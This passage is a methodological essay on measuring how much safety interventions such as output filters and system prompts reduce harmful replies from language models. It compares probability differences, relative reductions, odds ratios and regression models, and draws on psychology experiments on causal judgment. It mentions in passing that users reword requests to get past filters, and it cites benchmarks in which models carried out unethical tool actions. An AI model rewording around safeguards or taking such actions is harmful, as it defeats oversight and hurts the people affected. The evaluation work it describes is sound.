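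The argument doesn't automatically carry over to software. A filter that developers add to a finished model resembles penicillin, because the model was trained without it. But developers can also train a model with a system prompt always present, and the model may then behave safely only when that prompt is present. Removing the prompt could then lead to harmful answers to requests that an ordinary model would refuse, a kind of dependence that Huitfeldt and colleagues find implausible in medicine. People who want harmful answers can also reword a request until it gets past the filter, and the successful wordings will become more common in later traffic.

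Evaluators can often look at the mechanism instead. When an output filter replaces a harmful reply with a fixed refusal, the result is harmless whatever the model had written, so the relative reduction is the natural measure. The argument for this measure is weaker when a system prompt addresses one danger but the judge counts every kind of harm. Huitfeldt and colleagues make a similar exception for deaths from all causes, since a drug that cures one disease does not protect a patient from the others. They describe their argument as purely theoretical, though they cite earlier evidence that the risk ratio is stable for treatments that reduce risk.

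### Prompts on which harm rises

The relative reduction can hide harm that the intervention causes. In the breakdown of category B, 130 of the 200 prompts that had produced harm stopped doing so, and 30 of the other 800 began. If the model always chose the most likely token, chance played no part in these changes, so the intervention stopped 65% of the original harm and created new harm on 3.75% of the remaining prompts. The relative reduction of 50% combines the two effects. An evaluator who had just the two harm rates could conclude only that the intervention stopped between 50% and 100% of the original harm. It would have stopped 100% if all 200 prompts had become safe and 100 others had become harmful.

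A safety intervention could cause new harm. For example, a system prompt that asks a model to discuss drug safety openly might lead it to give a dose it would otherwise have withheld. A filter that only deletes replies can't cause new harm, but one that passes blocked requests to a second model can, if the second model gives a harmful answer where the first would have refused.

When models choose tokens at random, one attempt per condition is not enough to identify the affected prompts. Suppose a prompt produces harm on 30% of attempts, with or without the intervention. An evaluator who tries it once in each condition will see harm disappear 21% of the time and appear another 21% of the time. Some of the 30 prompts that got worse could be like this.

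Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. An evaluator might send the same prompt 20 times without the intervention and 20 times with it, starting a new conversation each time. If harmful replies rise from two to 12, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a rise at least that large in only about one in 900 comparisons with 14 harmful replies among the 40. A test of 1,000 prompts could still produce one or two such rises by chance, so the evaluator should rerun the suspicious prompts and judge them on the new results alone.

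Even running each prompt repeatedly shows only the net effect on that prompt. If harmful replies fall from 12 in 20 to 6 in 20, some of the random draws that led to a harmless reply without the intervention may lead to a harmful one with it. But developers usually need to know which prompts have become more dangerous, and repeated runs can show that.

### The probability of necessity

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causal reasoning, defines a related quantity called the probability of necessity. It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both occurred. Here, the outcome is a harmful reply and the cause is the absence of the intervention. This gives the probability that the intervention would have prevented a harmful reply that the model gave without it. If the intervention never causes harm and both conditions use the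 same prompts, this probability equals the relative reduction.

Courts face this question when someone exposed to a danger falls ill. Glymour derives the standard legal formula from Cheng's model. The formula takes the rate of illness in exposed people, subtracts the rate in unexposed people, and divides the result by the rate in exposed people. In one set of data on children in southern Utah, there were 30 leukemia deaths in 691,300 person-years with high exposure to fallout from nuclear tests, and 16 in 590,100 with low exposure. The formula gives a probability of about 38% that high exposure caused a given death in the first group. Replacing exposure to fallout with the absence of a filter turns the formula into (p0 − p1)/p0. Strictly, Glymour's version gives the probability that the exposure alone was responsible, a distinction that matters more when several safeguards act together.

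Pearl also defines a probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that a cause would produce an outcome where both are absent. Cheng and Novick equate it with generative power. If the outcome is a harmless reply, the intervention raises its rate from 1 − p0 to 1 − p1, and the generative formula again gives (p0 − p1)/p0. The 75% in category A is therefore both the probability that leaving out the intervention was necessary for a harmful reply and the probability that adding it would be sufficient for a harmless one.

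An incident investigator can use this number to estimate whether the filter would have prevented a harmful reply. If the model gave someone dangerous information about weapons while the filter was off, there is a 75% chance that the filter would have stopped that reply, provided the request resembled those in the test. The share of harmless replies that depended on the filter is a different quantity. In category A, 990 of 1,000 replies are harmless with the filter, and 960 would have been harmless without it, so only 3% of the harmless replies depended on it, not 75%. The figures are 11% in category B and 50% in C.

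### Can anyone check the assumptions?

Luhmann and Ahn (2005), in *The Meaning and Computation of Causal Power*, doubt that people can learn causal powers in the way Cheng describes. The calculation assumes, among other things, that the causes act independently. Luhmann and Ahn object that these assumptions are unrealistic and that nobody has validated them individually. They argue that if even one is false, a person should withhold judgment.

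A single prompt category illustrates the objection. The formula computes power from two measured numbers, p0 and p1. Any fall in harm gives a power between 0 and 100%, so no result could reveal that the intervention and the background had failed to act independently. A power of 50% might mean that the filter has an even chance of stopping each harmful reply, or that it always stops half of the prompts and never the rest.

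Cheng and Novick reply that scientists rarely test a theory's assumptions individually, because many of them concern things nobody can observe. Scientists instead test the predictions that follow from all the assumptions together. People likewise start with simple assumptions as working hypotheses and replace them when predictions fail. For example, a traveler in a new country assumes that soap will kill germs there, although something in the water might interfere. Someone who refused to generalize before checking every assumption could never act.

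The formula also doesn't depend on one particular set of assumptions. Cheng and Novick imagine a person who believes that dried citrus peel repels beetles, when in fact only orange peel does. A test with three bags of orange peel and three of lemon gives citrus peel a power of 50%. That figure doesn't describe any single bag, but it correctly predicts the result for any collection in which half the citrus peel is orange. More generally, the formula remains useful if the factors that interact with a cause are as common in the new setting as in the old one. Likewise, a power of 50% for a filter that catches only plain requests remains useful as long as the share of harm that comes from plain requests stays the same.

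Evaluators of language models can choose their prompts and compare results across categories, whereas the people in this debate have to learn from whatever events they happen to see. If the intervention in the constructed example had one fixed power, it would have removed about the same share of harm in A, B and C. The measured shares were 75%, 50% and 25%, with standard errors of only a few points, which rules that out. An engineer who used the 75% from category A to predict the result for C would have expected a harm rate of 20%, but the actual rate was 60%.

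## Third view: model the harm rates by regression

An evaluator can also allow for effects that differ between categories by modeling the harm rates with regression. Supporters of this method fit one equation to all the responses in the test, with terms for the category, the prompt, the intervention and anything else that might matter, such as the language. Most of them measure the intervention's effect in odds instead of probabilities.

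### The odds ratio

The odds of harm are the number of harmful replies divided by the number of harmless ones, or p/(1 − p). In category C, the model gave 800 harmful replies and 200 harmless ones without the intervention, so the odds were 4. With it, the odds were 600/400, or 1.5. The odds ratio is therefore 1.5/4 = 0.375, and a lower ratio means a larger reduction in the odds. The same calculation gives 0.24 in category A and 0.44 in B.

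| Category | p0 | p1 | ΔP | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weapons | 4% | 1% | −3 points | 75% | 0.24 |
| B: hate | 20% | 10% | −10 points | 50% | 0.44 |
| C: adversarially worded requests | 80% | 60% | −20 points | 25% | 0.375 |
| All 3,000 prompts | 34.7% | 23.7% | −11 points | 32% | 0.58 |

The order from largest effect to smallest is C, B, A by probability difference; A, B, C by relative reduction; and A, C, B by odds ratio.

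When harm is rare, the odds are almost the same as the probability, so in category A the odds ratio of 0.24 is close to the ratio of the harm rates, 0.25. In category C, where harm is common, the odds ratio is 0.375 but the ratio of the harm rates is 0.75. Someone who mistook the odds ratio for a ratio of rates would think the intervention had removed 62.5% of the harm in C, when it removed 25%.

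The odds ratio gives the same prediction whether the evaluator counts harmful or harmless replies, whereas ratios of rates gave two different predictions for a category with a baseline harm rate of 40%. The baseline odds of harm in that category are 0.67, and multiplying them by the odds ratio of 0.375 gives 0.25, which is a harm rate of 20%. The odds of a harmless reply start at 1.5 and rise by a factor of 1/0.375 to 4, which is 80% harmless. An odds ratio also can't produce a prediction below 0% or above 100%.

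### One equation for the whole test

Regression uses the natural logarithm of the odds, known as the log-odds or logit. It is zero when the probability is 50%, negative below that and positive above it, and it has no upper or lower limit, so an evaluator can add terms to it freely. For a safety intervention, the equation might be:

logit(p) = category intercept + intervention effect + category-by-intervention term + prompt effect

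The category intercept is the log-odds of harm without the intervention. In category B, it is −1.39, which corresponds to a harm rate of 20%. The intervention effect is the amount added to the log-odds when the intervention is on. If B is the reference category, the effect is −0.81. Raising e to that power gives the odds ratio of 0.44.

The category-by-intervention term, which statisticians call an interaction, is the further change in another category. It is −0.61 in A and −0.17 in C. To find the harm rate in C with the intervention, the evaluator starts from C's intercept of 1.39 and adds −0.81 and −0.17. The result, 0.41, corresponds to 60%. (These values leave out the prompt effect.)

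The prompt effect is positive for prompts that are more likely than others in their category to produce harm, and negative for those that are less likely. Estimating each effect separately would take a lot of data, so statisticians usually assume that the effects follow a bell curve around zero and estimate its width. A regression that combines ordinary coefficients with effects of this kind is called a mixed-effects model. Including the prompt effect also keeps the evaluator from treating 20 attempts at one prompt as attempts at 20 different prompts.

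Prompt effects can be large. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) gave four models 363 harmful prompts in English and Mexican Spanish, each with and without an image. Nine native speakers of each language rated the responses, producing 52,272 ratings. The regression included three categories of harm and allowed the effect of language to differ between them. The prompt effects had a standard deviation of 1.74 on the log-odds scale, so a prompt one standard deviation above average has 5.7 times the average prompt's odds of producing harm. If the average prompt produced harm 10% of the time, that prompt would do so 39% of the time, and a prompt one standard deviation below average would do so 2% of the time. Ford and colleagues conclude that prompts account for more of the variation than models do.

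Their results also show why interactions matter. The share of ratings that counted a response as harmful fell from 50.5% in English to 32.0% in Spanish for the model Pixtral Large, but rose from 31.2% to 35.6% for Qwen Omni. A regression with a single language term for all the models would have missed that these two switched order.

Regression can adjust for differences between the prompts in the two conditions, as long as the evaluator has recorded them. The adjustment matters for comparisons like the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 in the Microsoft corpus, but not when both conditions use the same prompts.

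The regression also lets the evaluator test whether the effect differs between categories. In the constructed example, the three odds ratios are 0.24, 0.44 and 0.375. If the true ratio were the same everywhere, chance would produce differences at least this large about 23% of the time. This test treats the two conditions as separate samples, and one that used the pairing of the prompts would be more sensitive. The evaluator could therefore try leaving out the interactions and using a single odds ratio of about 0.39. Applied to the observed baselines, that ratio gives treated harm rates of 1.6%, 8.9% and 60.9%, compared with actual rates of 1%, 10% and 60%. A single odds ratio describes all three categories fairly well, although the effects seemed very different when measured as a difference or a share.

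### A system prompt tested on 30 models

In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) used this kind of regression to study a safety intervention. They wrote 108 clearly unethical workplace requests in 11 categories and gave them to 30 models that could use software tools, for example to filter job applicants or delete files. A response counted as harmful if the model used a tool to carry out the request. Each request came in five languages and six versions with different kinds of social pressure, such as an appeal to a manager's authority. The models received each version under a neutral system prompt and under an "ethical" one, which added instructions to evaluate requests carefully and refuse harmful ones.

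Harmful actions fell from 13.64% of responses with the neutral prompt to 2.76% with the ethical one. The regression, which had terms for the system prompt, language, category, type of pressure and model, gave an odds ratio of 11.47 for the neutral prompt against the ethical one. Inverting this gives an odds ratio of 0.087 for the ethical prompt against the neutral one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.15. Bonás and colleagues calculated the interval to allow for similarity between responses from the same model. Treating all 174,928 responses as independent would have made it misleadingly narrow.

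The number of responses is that low because Bonás and colleagues left out three of the 30 models, which never took a harmful action. The best-fitting coefficient for such a model is minus infinity, a problem known as separation. The odds ratio therefore describes only the 27 models that took harmful actions, whereas the two harm rates cover all 30.

Their regression has category terms but no category-by-intervention terms, so it allows for different baselines but assumes the same odds ratio in every category. The published rates suggest that the effect varied. Harmful actions fell from 21.23% to 4.83% in the justice and non-discrimination category, and from 6.79% to 0.51% in the sycophancy category. Justice and non-discrimination had the larger fall in percentage points (16.4 against 6.3), but sycophancy had the larger relative reduction (92% against 77%) and the lower odds ratio (0.07 against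 0.19). Adding interaction terms would have let Bonás and colleagues test whether the odds ratios differed by more than chance.

### Partial pooling

Interactions are hard to estimate in small categories. Suppose a fourth category has only 20 prompts, and the intervention reduces the harmful replies from eight to two. The change in log-odds is about −1.8, with a standard error of about 0.9, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a nearly complete one. The evaluator could report this estimate or use the average over all categories instead. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each category's estimate towards the average, and moves it further if the category's data are weak.

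Say the average change in log-odds is −1.0 and the true effects vary between categories with a standard deviation of 0.4. The evaluator weights each source of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error or standard deviation:

- the category's own data: 1/0.9² = 1.23
- the average over categories: 1/0.4² = 6.25

The category's data get 1.23/(1.23 + 6.25), or 16.5% of the weight. The pooled estimate is

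0.165 × (−1.8) + 0.835 × (−1.0) = −1.13

As an odds ratio, the estimate moves from 0.17 to 0.32. At the category's baseline harm rate of 40%, the expected rate with the intervention is about 18%, not the 10% that the evaluator saw. If the category had enough prompts to bring the standard error down to 0.2, its own data would get 80% of the weight and the estimated log odds ratio would be −1.64.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has promoted this approach for AI evaluations. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation data come in levels, with repeated attempts within questions, questions within subdomains and subdomains within domains. Their software fits regressions with effects at each level. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a range of plausible values for each effect, updates that range with the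 data and reports a probability distribution instead of a single estimate. They say the method remains stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, whereas a conventional t-test needs at least 20 to 30 in each group.

The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary describes three trials, all of model capabilities rather than safety. In one, a single model took several tests with different numbers of questions. The regression could use all the data, while a t-test would have required discarding some answers or padding the shorter sets. In another, which compared two models, the regression found differences similar to those from t-tests but gave more detail about their size and uncertainty. In the third, the regression handled tasks of varying difficulty, including some that the models always solved and some that they never solved.

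A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared four ways of calculating uncertainty. Methods that ignored the levels gave biased estimates, which could lead evaluators to see differences between models that weren't real. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the levels by repeatedly drawing whole groups of questions at random and recalculating the result, but its estimates changed a lot with the amount of data. For the effect of extra reasoning on a test of multi-step tasks, the multilevel regression's estimates were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

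Stable estimates can still be wrong, because pooling assumes that the categories resemble one another. That assumption is risky when the evaluator is looking for the one category where a safeguard fails. *SafeMath* found such a category in bomb making. Suppose the 20 prompts in the small category had produced eight harmful replies both with and without the intervention. With the same average and spread, the pooled estimate would be −0.72, so an evaluator would report that the intervention had roughly halved the odds of harm in a category where the number of harmful replies had not changed.

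The extreme case is a category with no harmful replies in either condition, such as single child-safety requests to Claude Opus 5. Its data provide no information about the effect, so they get no weight and the category's pooled estimate is the average across categories. A reader who sees an odds ratio of 0.37 beside that category could easily believe it was measured there. Evaluators who use partial pooling should publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates.

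The result also depends on the standard deviation between categories, which is hard to estimate from only a few of them. Doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8 would change the estimate for the small category from −1.13 to −1.35. Such estimates can vary widely between methods. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used several methods to divide the variation in test results between tasks, models and the interactions between them. A Bayesian regression attributed 1% to 11% of the variation to the interactions, while a different method attributed 40% to 57% on the same benchmarks. The paper recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods when data are sparse, and regressions that give a single best estimate only when the data cover the combinations densely.

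### Why the overall odds ratio is outside the range

In the last row of the table of measures, the odds ratio is between 0.24 and 0.44 in each of the three categories but 0.58 for all the prompts together. No weighted average of the three could give 0.58, so the odds ratio is not collapsible.

The same thing happens inside a single category. Suppose half of its prompts produce harm 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and the intervention has an odds ratio of 0.25 for every prompt. The harm rate falls from 80% to 50% in the first half and from 20% to 5.9% in the second. The overall harm rate falls from 50% to 27.9%, which is an odds ratio of 0.39. The overall ratio therefore makes the intervention look weaker than it is for each prompt.

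The discrepancy comes from how each measure relates p1 to p0, not from a difference in the mix, since the prompts were identical in both conditions. Huitfeldt and colleagues write each measure as a function that takes the baseline rate and returns the treated rate. For a fixed probability difference or a fixed relative reduction, the graph of this function is a straight line, so applying the function to the average baseline gives the average treated rate. For a fixed odds ratio, the graph is a curve, so applying the function to the average baseline gives a different number from the average treated rate.

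So the odds ratio for an intervention depends on what else is in the regression. Adding a term for something that affects the harm rate usually moves the ratio further from 1, even when there was no imbalance to correct. In the study by Bonás and colleagues, the raw harm rates of 13.64% and 2.76% give an odds ratio of 0.18, but the regression gave 0.087. The main reason for the difference is that the regression compared each model with itself, and the models it included had very different harm rates, from 0.05% to 46% over both system prompts. Imbalance doesn't explain the difference, because every request appeared under both system prompts. The regression also omitted the three harmless models, but leaving them out of the raw figures barely changes the ratio.

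Both figures are correct. The 0.087 describes the change in odds for a given model and kind of request, and the 0.18 describes the change over the whole collection. But evaluators who analyze the same data with different regression terms will publish different odds ratios, and a reader might conclude that they disagree about how well the intervention works.

### Is the odds ratio independent of the baseline?

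Some statisticians defend the odds ratio by arguing that it doesn't depend on the baseline. Huitfeldt and colleagues report that Doi and colleagues made this claim in 2020. If it were true, an evaluator could measure the ratio in one category and apply it to another with a very different harm rate.

Huitfeldt and colleagues expect a stable effect when a switch is equally common in two groups, but they argue that this reasoning cannot apply to the odds ratio. Suppose that an equally common switch did guarantee equal odds ratios. The switch would be just as common in the merged group, so the merged group would have the same odds ratio too. But merging two groups with the same odds ratio and different baselines gives a ratio closer to 1. In the imagined category, two halves with a ratio of 0.25 combined to give 0.39. The contradiction is avoided only if the treatment has no effect or the two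 groups have the same baseline, and in either case every other measure is also equal between the groups.

Huitfeldt and colleagues caution against generalizing too far from this. The odds ratio could still happen to be similar in many categories, or be stable for some other reason. One possible reason is how language models choose the next token. The log-odds between two candidate tokens are proportional to the difference in their scores. If an intervention always lowered the score of the token that begins a harmful answer by the same amount relative to the token that begins a refusal, the odds ratio between those tokens would be the same for every prompt.

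That is a weak basis for trusting the measure across whole categories. A complete reply depends on many tokens, and an intervention need not change their scores by a constant amount. Even if it did, the constant odds ratio would apply only to individual prompts. A category with a wider range of prompts would have an overall odds ratio closer to 1, so two categories could have different odds ratios even if the intervention had the same effect on every prompt in both.

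### Turning the results back into harm rates

The effect of a change in odds on the harm rate also depends on the starting rate, as Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They analyzed 20,812 attempts to provoke harmful replies. Their regression treated the effects of the three harm domains and the five target models as draws from bell curves, like the prompt effects above. A typical shift between domains changed the odds of harm by a factor of 1.24, and a typical shift between target models by a factor of 1.31. A factor of 1.31 raises a rate of 50% to 57%, but a rate of 1% only to 1.3%.

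Evaluators can avoid both this problem and the lack of collapsibility by using the regression to predict harm rates. For each prompt in the population of interest, they calculate the probability of harm twice, with the intervention switched off in the equation and then with it on. The average prediction is p0 with the intervention off and p1 with it on. They can then report the probability difference and the relative reduction. For the imagined category with two kinds of prompt, the predictions average 50% and 27.9%, so the difference is −22 points and the relative reduction is 44%.

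To get a category's harm rate, evaluators have to average the rates for its individual prompts. Setting the prompt effect to zero gives the rate for one "average" prompt, which can differ from the category's rate. In the imagined category, the average log-odds of zero corresponds to a harm rate of 50%, and an odds ratio of 0.25 lowers that to 20%. The category's actual treated harm rate is 27.9%.

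The same predictions work for a different mix of prompts. If 90% of the requests on a live service were of the safer kind and 10% were of the more dangerous kind, the intervention would lower the harm rate from 26% to 10.3%, a relative reduction of 60%. The odds ratio for each prompt would still be 0.25. These estimates assume that the live requests resemble the tested ones.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that shows how the method works in practice. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial measured how much access to the models increased success, not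 the effect of a safeguard, but the statistical problem was the same as in a safeguard test with several small categories.

Only nine people completed the three core tasks. The completion rate was 5.2% among those with access to the models and 6.6% among those without, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. To get more from the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian regression on the log-odds scale, with partial pooling across tasks and an effect for each participant's skill, and converted the results into ratios of success rates. The estimated ratio was 1.32 for the core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this kind, including untested ones, it was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

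Pooling moved the estimate from below 1 to above it, because participants with access to the models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. All three intervals include 1, so the trial didn't settle whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues also report that they chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results.

They prevented a likely misunderstanding by reporting ratios of rates. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with access to the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The success rate was about 1.25 times as high with access, but the odds ratio is 1.8. Many readers would take 1.8 to mean that success was 80% more likely.

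### The choice of link

Regression can use scales other than log-odds. The function that connects the probability to the sum of the terms is called the link, and each common link keeps a different measure of the effect constant across categories. If the evaluator models the probability itself, the intervention subtracts the same number of percentage points in every category. The logit link, which uses log-odds, gives every category the same odds ratio.

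With a log link, the equation describes the logarithm of the harm rate:

log(p) = category intercept + intervention effect

If the intervention effect is b, then p1 = p0 × e^b, and the relative reduction is 1 − e^b whatever the baseline. If b is −0.69, for example, the intervention prevents half of the harm in every category. A log link without category-by-intervention terms therefore makes preventive power constant across categories. For an intervention that causes refusals, an evaluator can assume constant generative power by modeling the logarithm of the share of requests that the model doesn't refuse.

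The choice of link can determine whether an intervention's effect seems to differ by category. In the constructed example, the test with a logit link shows no clear evidence that the effect varies, since chance alone would produce such differences with a probability of 23%. With a log link, the same test on the same harm rates gives a probability of about 0.003%. An evaluator therefore can't say whether the effect differs by category without specifying how the effect is measured.

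If the equation includes an interaction for every category, it has enough terms to reproduce all six harm rates exactly, so the choice of link doesn't change the fitted rates. The choice matters when the evaluator leaves out interactions or pools them. Partial pooling on the logit scale pulls the categories towards a common odds ratio, while on the log scale it pulls them towards a common share of harm prevented. The log link matches how an output filter works if the filter catches a fixed proportion of harmful replies.

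The log link can predict harm rates above 100%. Suppose disguised wording doubles the harm rate in most categories. In a category where plain requests already produce harm 60% of the time, the equation would predict 120% for disguised ones. The logit link can't predict rates above 100%, which is one reason to fit the regression on the log-odds scale, with interactions where the data can support them, even when the evaluator plans to report the share of harm prevented.

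## Do people judge an intervention by its baseline, and should they?

Whichever measure evaluators calculate, many readers will judge the intervention themselves from the harm rates with and without it. Readers who think in differences, shares or odds will rank the categories in the constructed example differently, so they could disagree about which category most needs another safeguard. Psychologists have studied which of these judgments people make, but they used invented vaccines and medicines, so applying their results to readers of AI evaluations takes some extrapolation.

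### Fifteen vaccines

Buehner, Cheng and Clifford asked 57 psychology students in Los Angeles to imagine they were virologists. For each of 15 vaccines, the students saw 16 laboratory records, one at a time and in random order. Eight were for rats that had received the vaccine and eight for rats that had not, and each showed whether the rat had caught the disease. The students then rated how strongly the vaccine prevented the disease, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (every time).

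Four of the vaccines lowered the disease rate by 25 percentage points, but from different baselines:

| Disease rate without vaccine | Disease rate with vaccine | Share of disease prevented | Odds ratio | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 72 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 0.33 | 59 |
| 75% | 50% | 33% | 0.33 | 43 |
| 100% | 75% | 25% | 0 | 21 |

If the students had judged by ΔP, the four ratings would have been about equal. Instead they fell as the baseline rose, as preventive power predicts. The odds ratio doesn't fit the ratings either. It is the same for the two middle vaccines, which the students rated 16 points apart, and it is zero, its strongest possible value, for the vaccine they rated lowest. (When every unvaccinated rat falls ill, the baseline odds are infinite, so a vaccine that saves even one rat has an odds ratio of zero.)

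Another 52 students judged whether certain rays made viruses mutate. When the rays raised the mutation rate by 25 percentage points, the mean rating went from 34 at a baseline of zero to 58 at a baseline of 75%. Generative power predicts this increase in ratings, because a high baseline leaves fewer viruses for the rays to affect.

A higher baseline therefore lowered ratings of causes that prevent something and raised ratings of causes that produce something. This is a problem for the Rescorla-Wagner model, an influential theory in which people strengthen or weaken a mental association whenever an outcome surprises them. In its simplest version, the association settles at ΔP, so the baseline should make no difference. With other settings, the baseline can matter, but it shifts both kinds of judgment in the same direction.

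### Ratings that causal power did not predict

Some ratings in the vaccine experiment did not match causal power. With four of the vaccines, no vaccinated rat fell ill, so their causal power was 100%. Yet the students' mean ratings fell from 94 to 85, 79 and 72 as the baseline dropped from 100% to 25%. They rated a vaccine that had kept eight rats from falling ill higher than one that had done so for two, although both were fully effective.

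They also gave credit to vaccines that did nothing. When the disease was equally common in both groups, the mean rating was 48 at a baseline of 25%, 34 at 50%, 23 at 75% and 9 at 100%. ΔP and power are zero in all four cases. Psychologists call this the outcome-density bias, in which people's judgment of a useless cause changes with how often the outcome occurs. Someone with the same bias reading a safety evaluation would credit a useless filter with preventing harm in categories where the model rarely produced any.

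For one vaccine, no rat in either group fell ill, so preventive power is undefined. Unlike Wu and Cheng's experiment, the task had no "I don't know" option. The ratings varied widely, with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 41.

Buehner, Cheng and Clifford found that a formula described the mean ratings fairly well. It starts at 57.6, subtracts 10.9 for each vaccinated rat that fell ill and adds 4.6 for each unvaccinated rat that did. Its result is within eight points of the mean rating for every vaccine except the one tested where there was no disease. The students therefore gave the treated group more than twice as much weight as the baseline. Jenkins and Ward's participants, who judged by the number of successes, had made a more extreme version of the same mistake.

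An average can hide different ways of judging. Buehner, Cheng and Clifford used a statistical procedure to divide the students into two groups according to how similar their answers were. The 23 students in one group gave ratings that mostly followed power, and the 34 in the other gave ratings closer to ΔP. The procedure would have produced two groups from any set of answers, so the split is weak evidence that people reason in two distinct ways, though it fits the researchers' proposed explanation.

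### An ambiguous question

They thought the students had understood the question in two ways. "How strongly does this vaccine prevent the disease?" can refer to the rats in the test, some of which would have stayed healthy anyway, or to rats that would all fall ill without the vaccine. Suppose a vaccine cuts the disease rate from 75% to 25%, and a student correctly works out that it stops two thirds of cases. The answer is then 50 for the rats in the test, since two thirds of 75 is 50, and 67 for rats that would all fall ill. A student who answers 50, which is ΔP, may therefore have judged the vaccine's power correctly.

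Their next experiment used a more precise question. Fifty-one students judged whether allergy medicines caused headaches, prevented them or had no effect. For each medicine, the students saw 72 patients, half of whom had taken the medicine, as smiling or frowning faces on a single screen. They read in the instructions that the company had divided the patients at random. Students who thought a medicine prevented headaches then imagined 100 people with headaches and estimated how many would not have one if they took the medicine.

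| Headache rate without medicine | Headache rate with medicine | ΔP | Share prevented | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | −50 points | 100% | 100 | 85.9 |
| 67% | 17% | −50 points | 75% | 75 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 25% | −75 points | 75% | 75 | 66.5 |
| 100% | 50% | −50 points | 50% | 50 | 44.5 |

The median answer matched the share prevented every time. Forty of the 51 students gave the medicine in the top row a higher number than the one in the third row, even though the top-row medicine had a smaller ΔP. The outcome-density bias also disappeared. Two other medicines had no effect, one at a baseline of 33% and one at 67%, and 47 of the 50 students who judged both said so. Across all ten medicines, 80% of the students followed power more often than any other rule.

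These results are weaker support for Cheng's theory than they may seem, because the correct answer to the question is preventive power almost by definition. They show that most people can work out the share prevented when asked. People who had learned only ΔP from the faces would have answered with ΔP. But the experiment doesn't show which quantity people think of when nobody specifies the 100 patients. The researchers changed the display and the instructions along with the question, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the wording.

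The display probably affected the answers. When 31 students in Sheffield saw the patients one at a time, their answers followed the same general pattern but varied much more. For the medicine that cut headaches from 100% to 50%, the median answer was 0. Twenty students correctly judged that the two useless medicines had no effect, but the others tended to think that the one with the 33% baseline prevented headaches and the one with the 67% baseline caused them.

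Buehner, Cheng and Clifford suspected that these students had misperceived the rates. In the vaccine experiment, the students' own estimates of the disease rates implied that the useless vaccines reduced disease by an average of about three points. At a baseline of 25%, a three-point reduction is a power of only 12%, well below the mean rating of 48. But larger errors in both directions could have partly canceled out in the average estimate. The rating scale stopped at zero, so only errors in the vaccine's favor could show up in the ratings.

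To test the suspicion, the researchers repeated the Sheffield experiment with 16 students and sometimes asked whether headaches had been more common, less common or equally common with the medicine. Seven students said "equally common" for both useless medicines, and the other nine misperceived at least one of the comparisons. No student who perceived equal rates for a medicine had credited it with an effect. However, this question came after the rating, so some students may have chosen the answer that matched their rating.

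### The case for the difference

Buehner and Cheng had first published the vaccine and ray data in *Causal Induction* (1997) and described them as strong support for causal power. In a 2000 critique, Lober and Shanks pointed to the ratings that varied when power was constant. They then ran six experiments, holding either power or ΔP constant and changing the other.

In three of the experiments, participants saw cases one at a time, but they saw 56 or 60 cases instead of 16, which gave them more data to judge from. In the other three, participants read summary totals, so they didn't have to remember individual cases. In one set of summaries, the outcome occurred in all 28 cases with the cause present, and in 21, 14, 7 or none of the 28 cases without it. The cause's power is 100% each time, but ΔP rises from 25 points to 100, and the ratings rose with it.

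Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, compared both measures with the ratings from the three summary experiments. After adjusting for uneven use of the rating scale, they found correlations of 0.98 for ΔP and 0.58 for power. Lober and Shanks found similar patterns in each participant's first set of cases, so the ratings did not depend on comparisons with earlier problems. In one of the experiments with single cases, however, ratings rose with power while ΔP stayed the same.

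Lober and Shanks still had to explain why the baseline had opposite effects in the vaccine and ray experiments. They argued that a disease and a mutation may attract different amounts of attention, which would justify different settings of the Rescorla-Wagner model. The headache experiments count against this explanation, because the outcome was a headache whether a medicine caused or prevented it, and the baseline still had opposite effects.

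Buehner, Cheng and Clifford attribute the ratings that followed ΔP to the ambiguous question, but readers of safety evaluations usually face the same ambiguity as people in the summary experiments. They see a table of totals and ask themselves how effective the intervention is, without specifying a group of prompts. Lober and Shanks's summaries described causes that make an outcome more common, so those causes are more like a filter that adds refusals than one that removes harm.

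Perales and Shanks later compared several models of such judgments across many experiments in *Models of covariation-based causal judgment* (2007). In the best model, people subtract the evidence against a causal relationship from the evidence for it. In category B of the constructed example, the 200 harmful replies without the intervention and the 900 harmless replies with it are evidence that it works. The other 900 replies are evidence against. The difference is 200 out of 2,000, or 10%, which is the size of ΔP. The two measures are always equal when the groups are the same size and every reply has the same weight. If readers give more weight to some of the counts, as the students in the vaccine experiment did, the result also depends on the baseline.

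### What people expect to stay the same

People may describe a cause's effect as a difference and still expect the cause's power to hold elsewhere. Liljeholm and Cheng (2007), in *When Is a Cause the "Same"?*, tested this without asking anyone how strong a cause was. Fifty students saw the results of two studies of allergy medicines that might cause headaches. Patients took medicine A in one study and both A and B in the other. The students then said whether B caused headaches. If A and B together seemed to have the same effect as A alone, the students could conclude that B added nothing.

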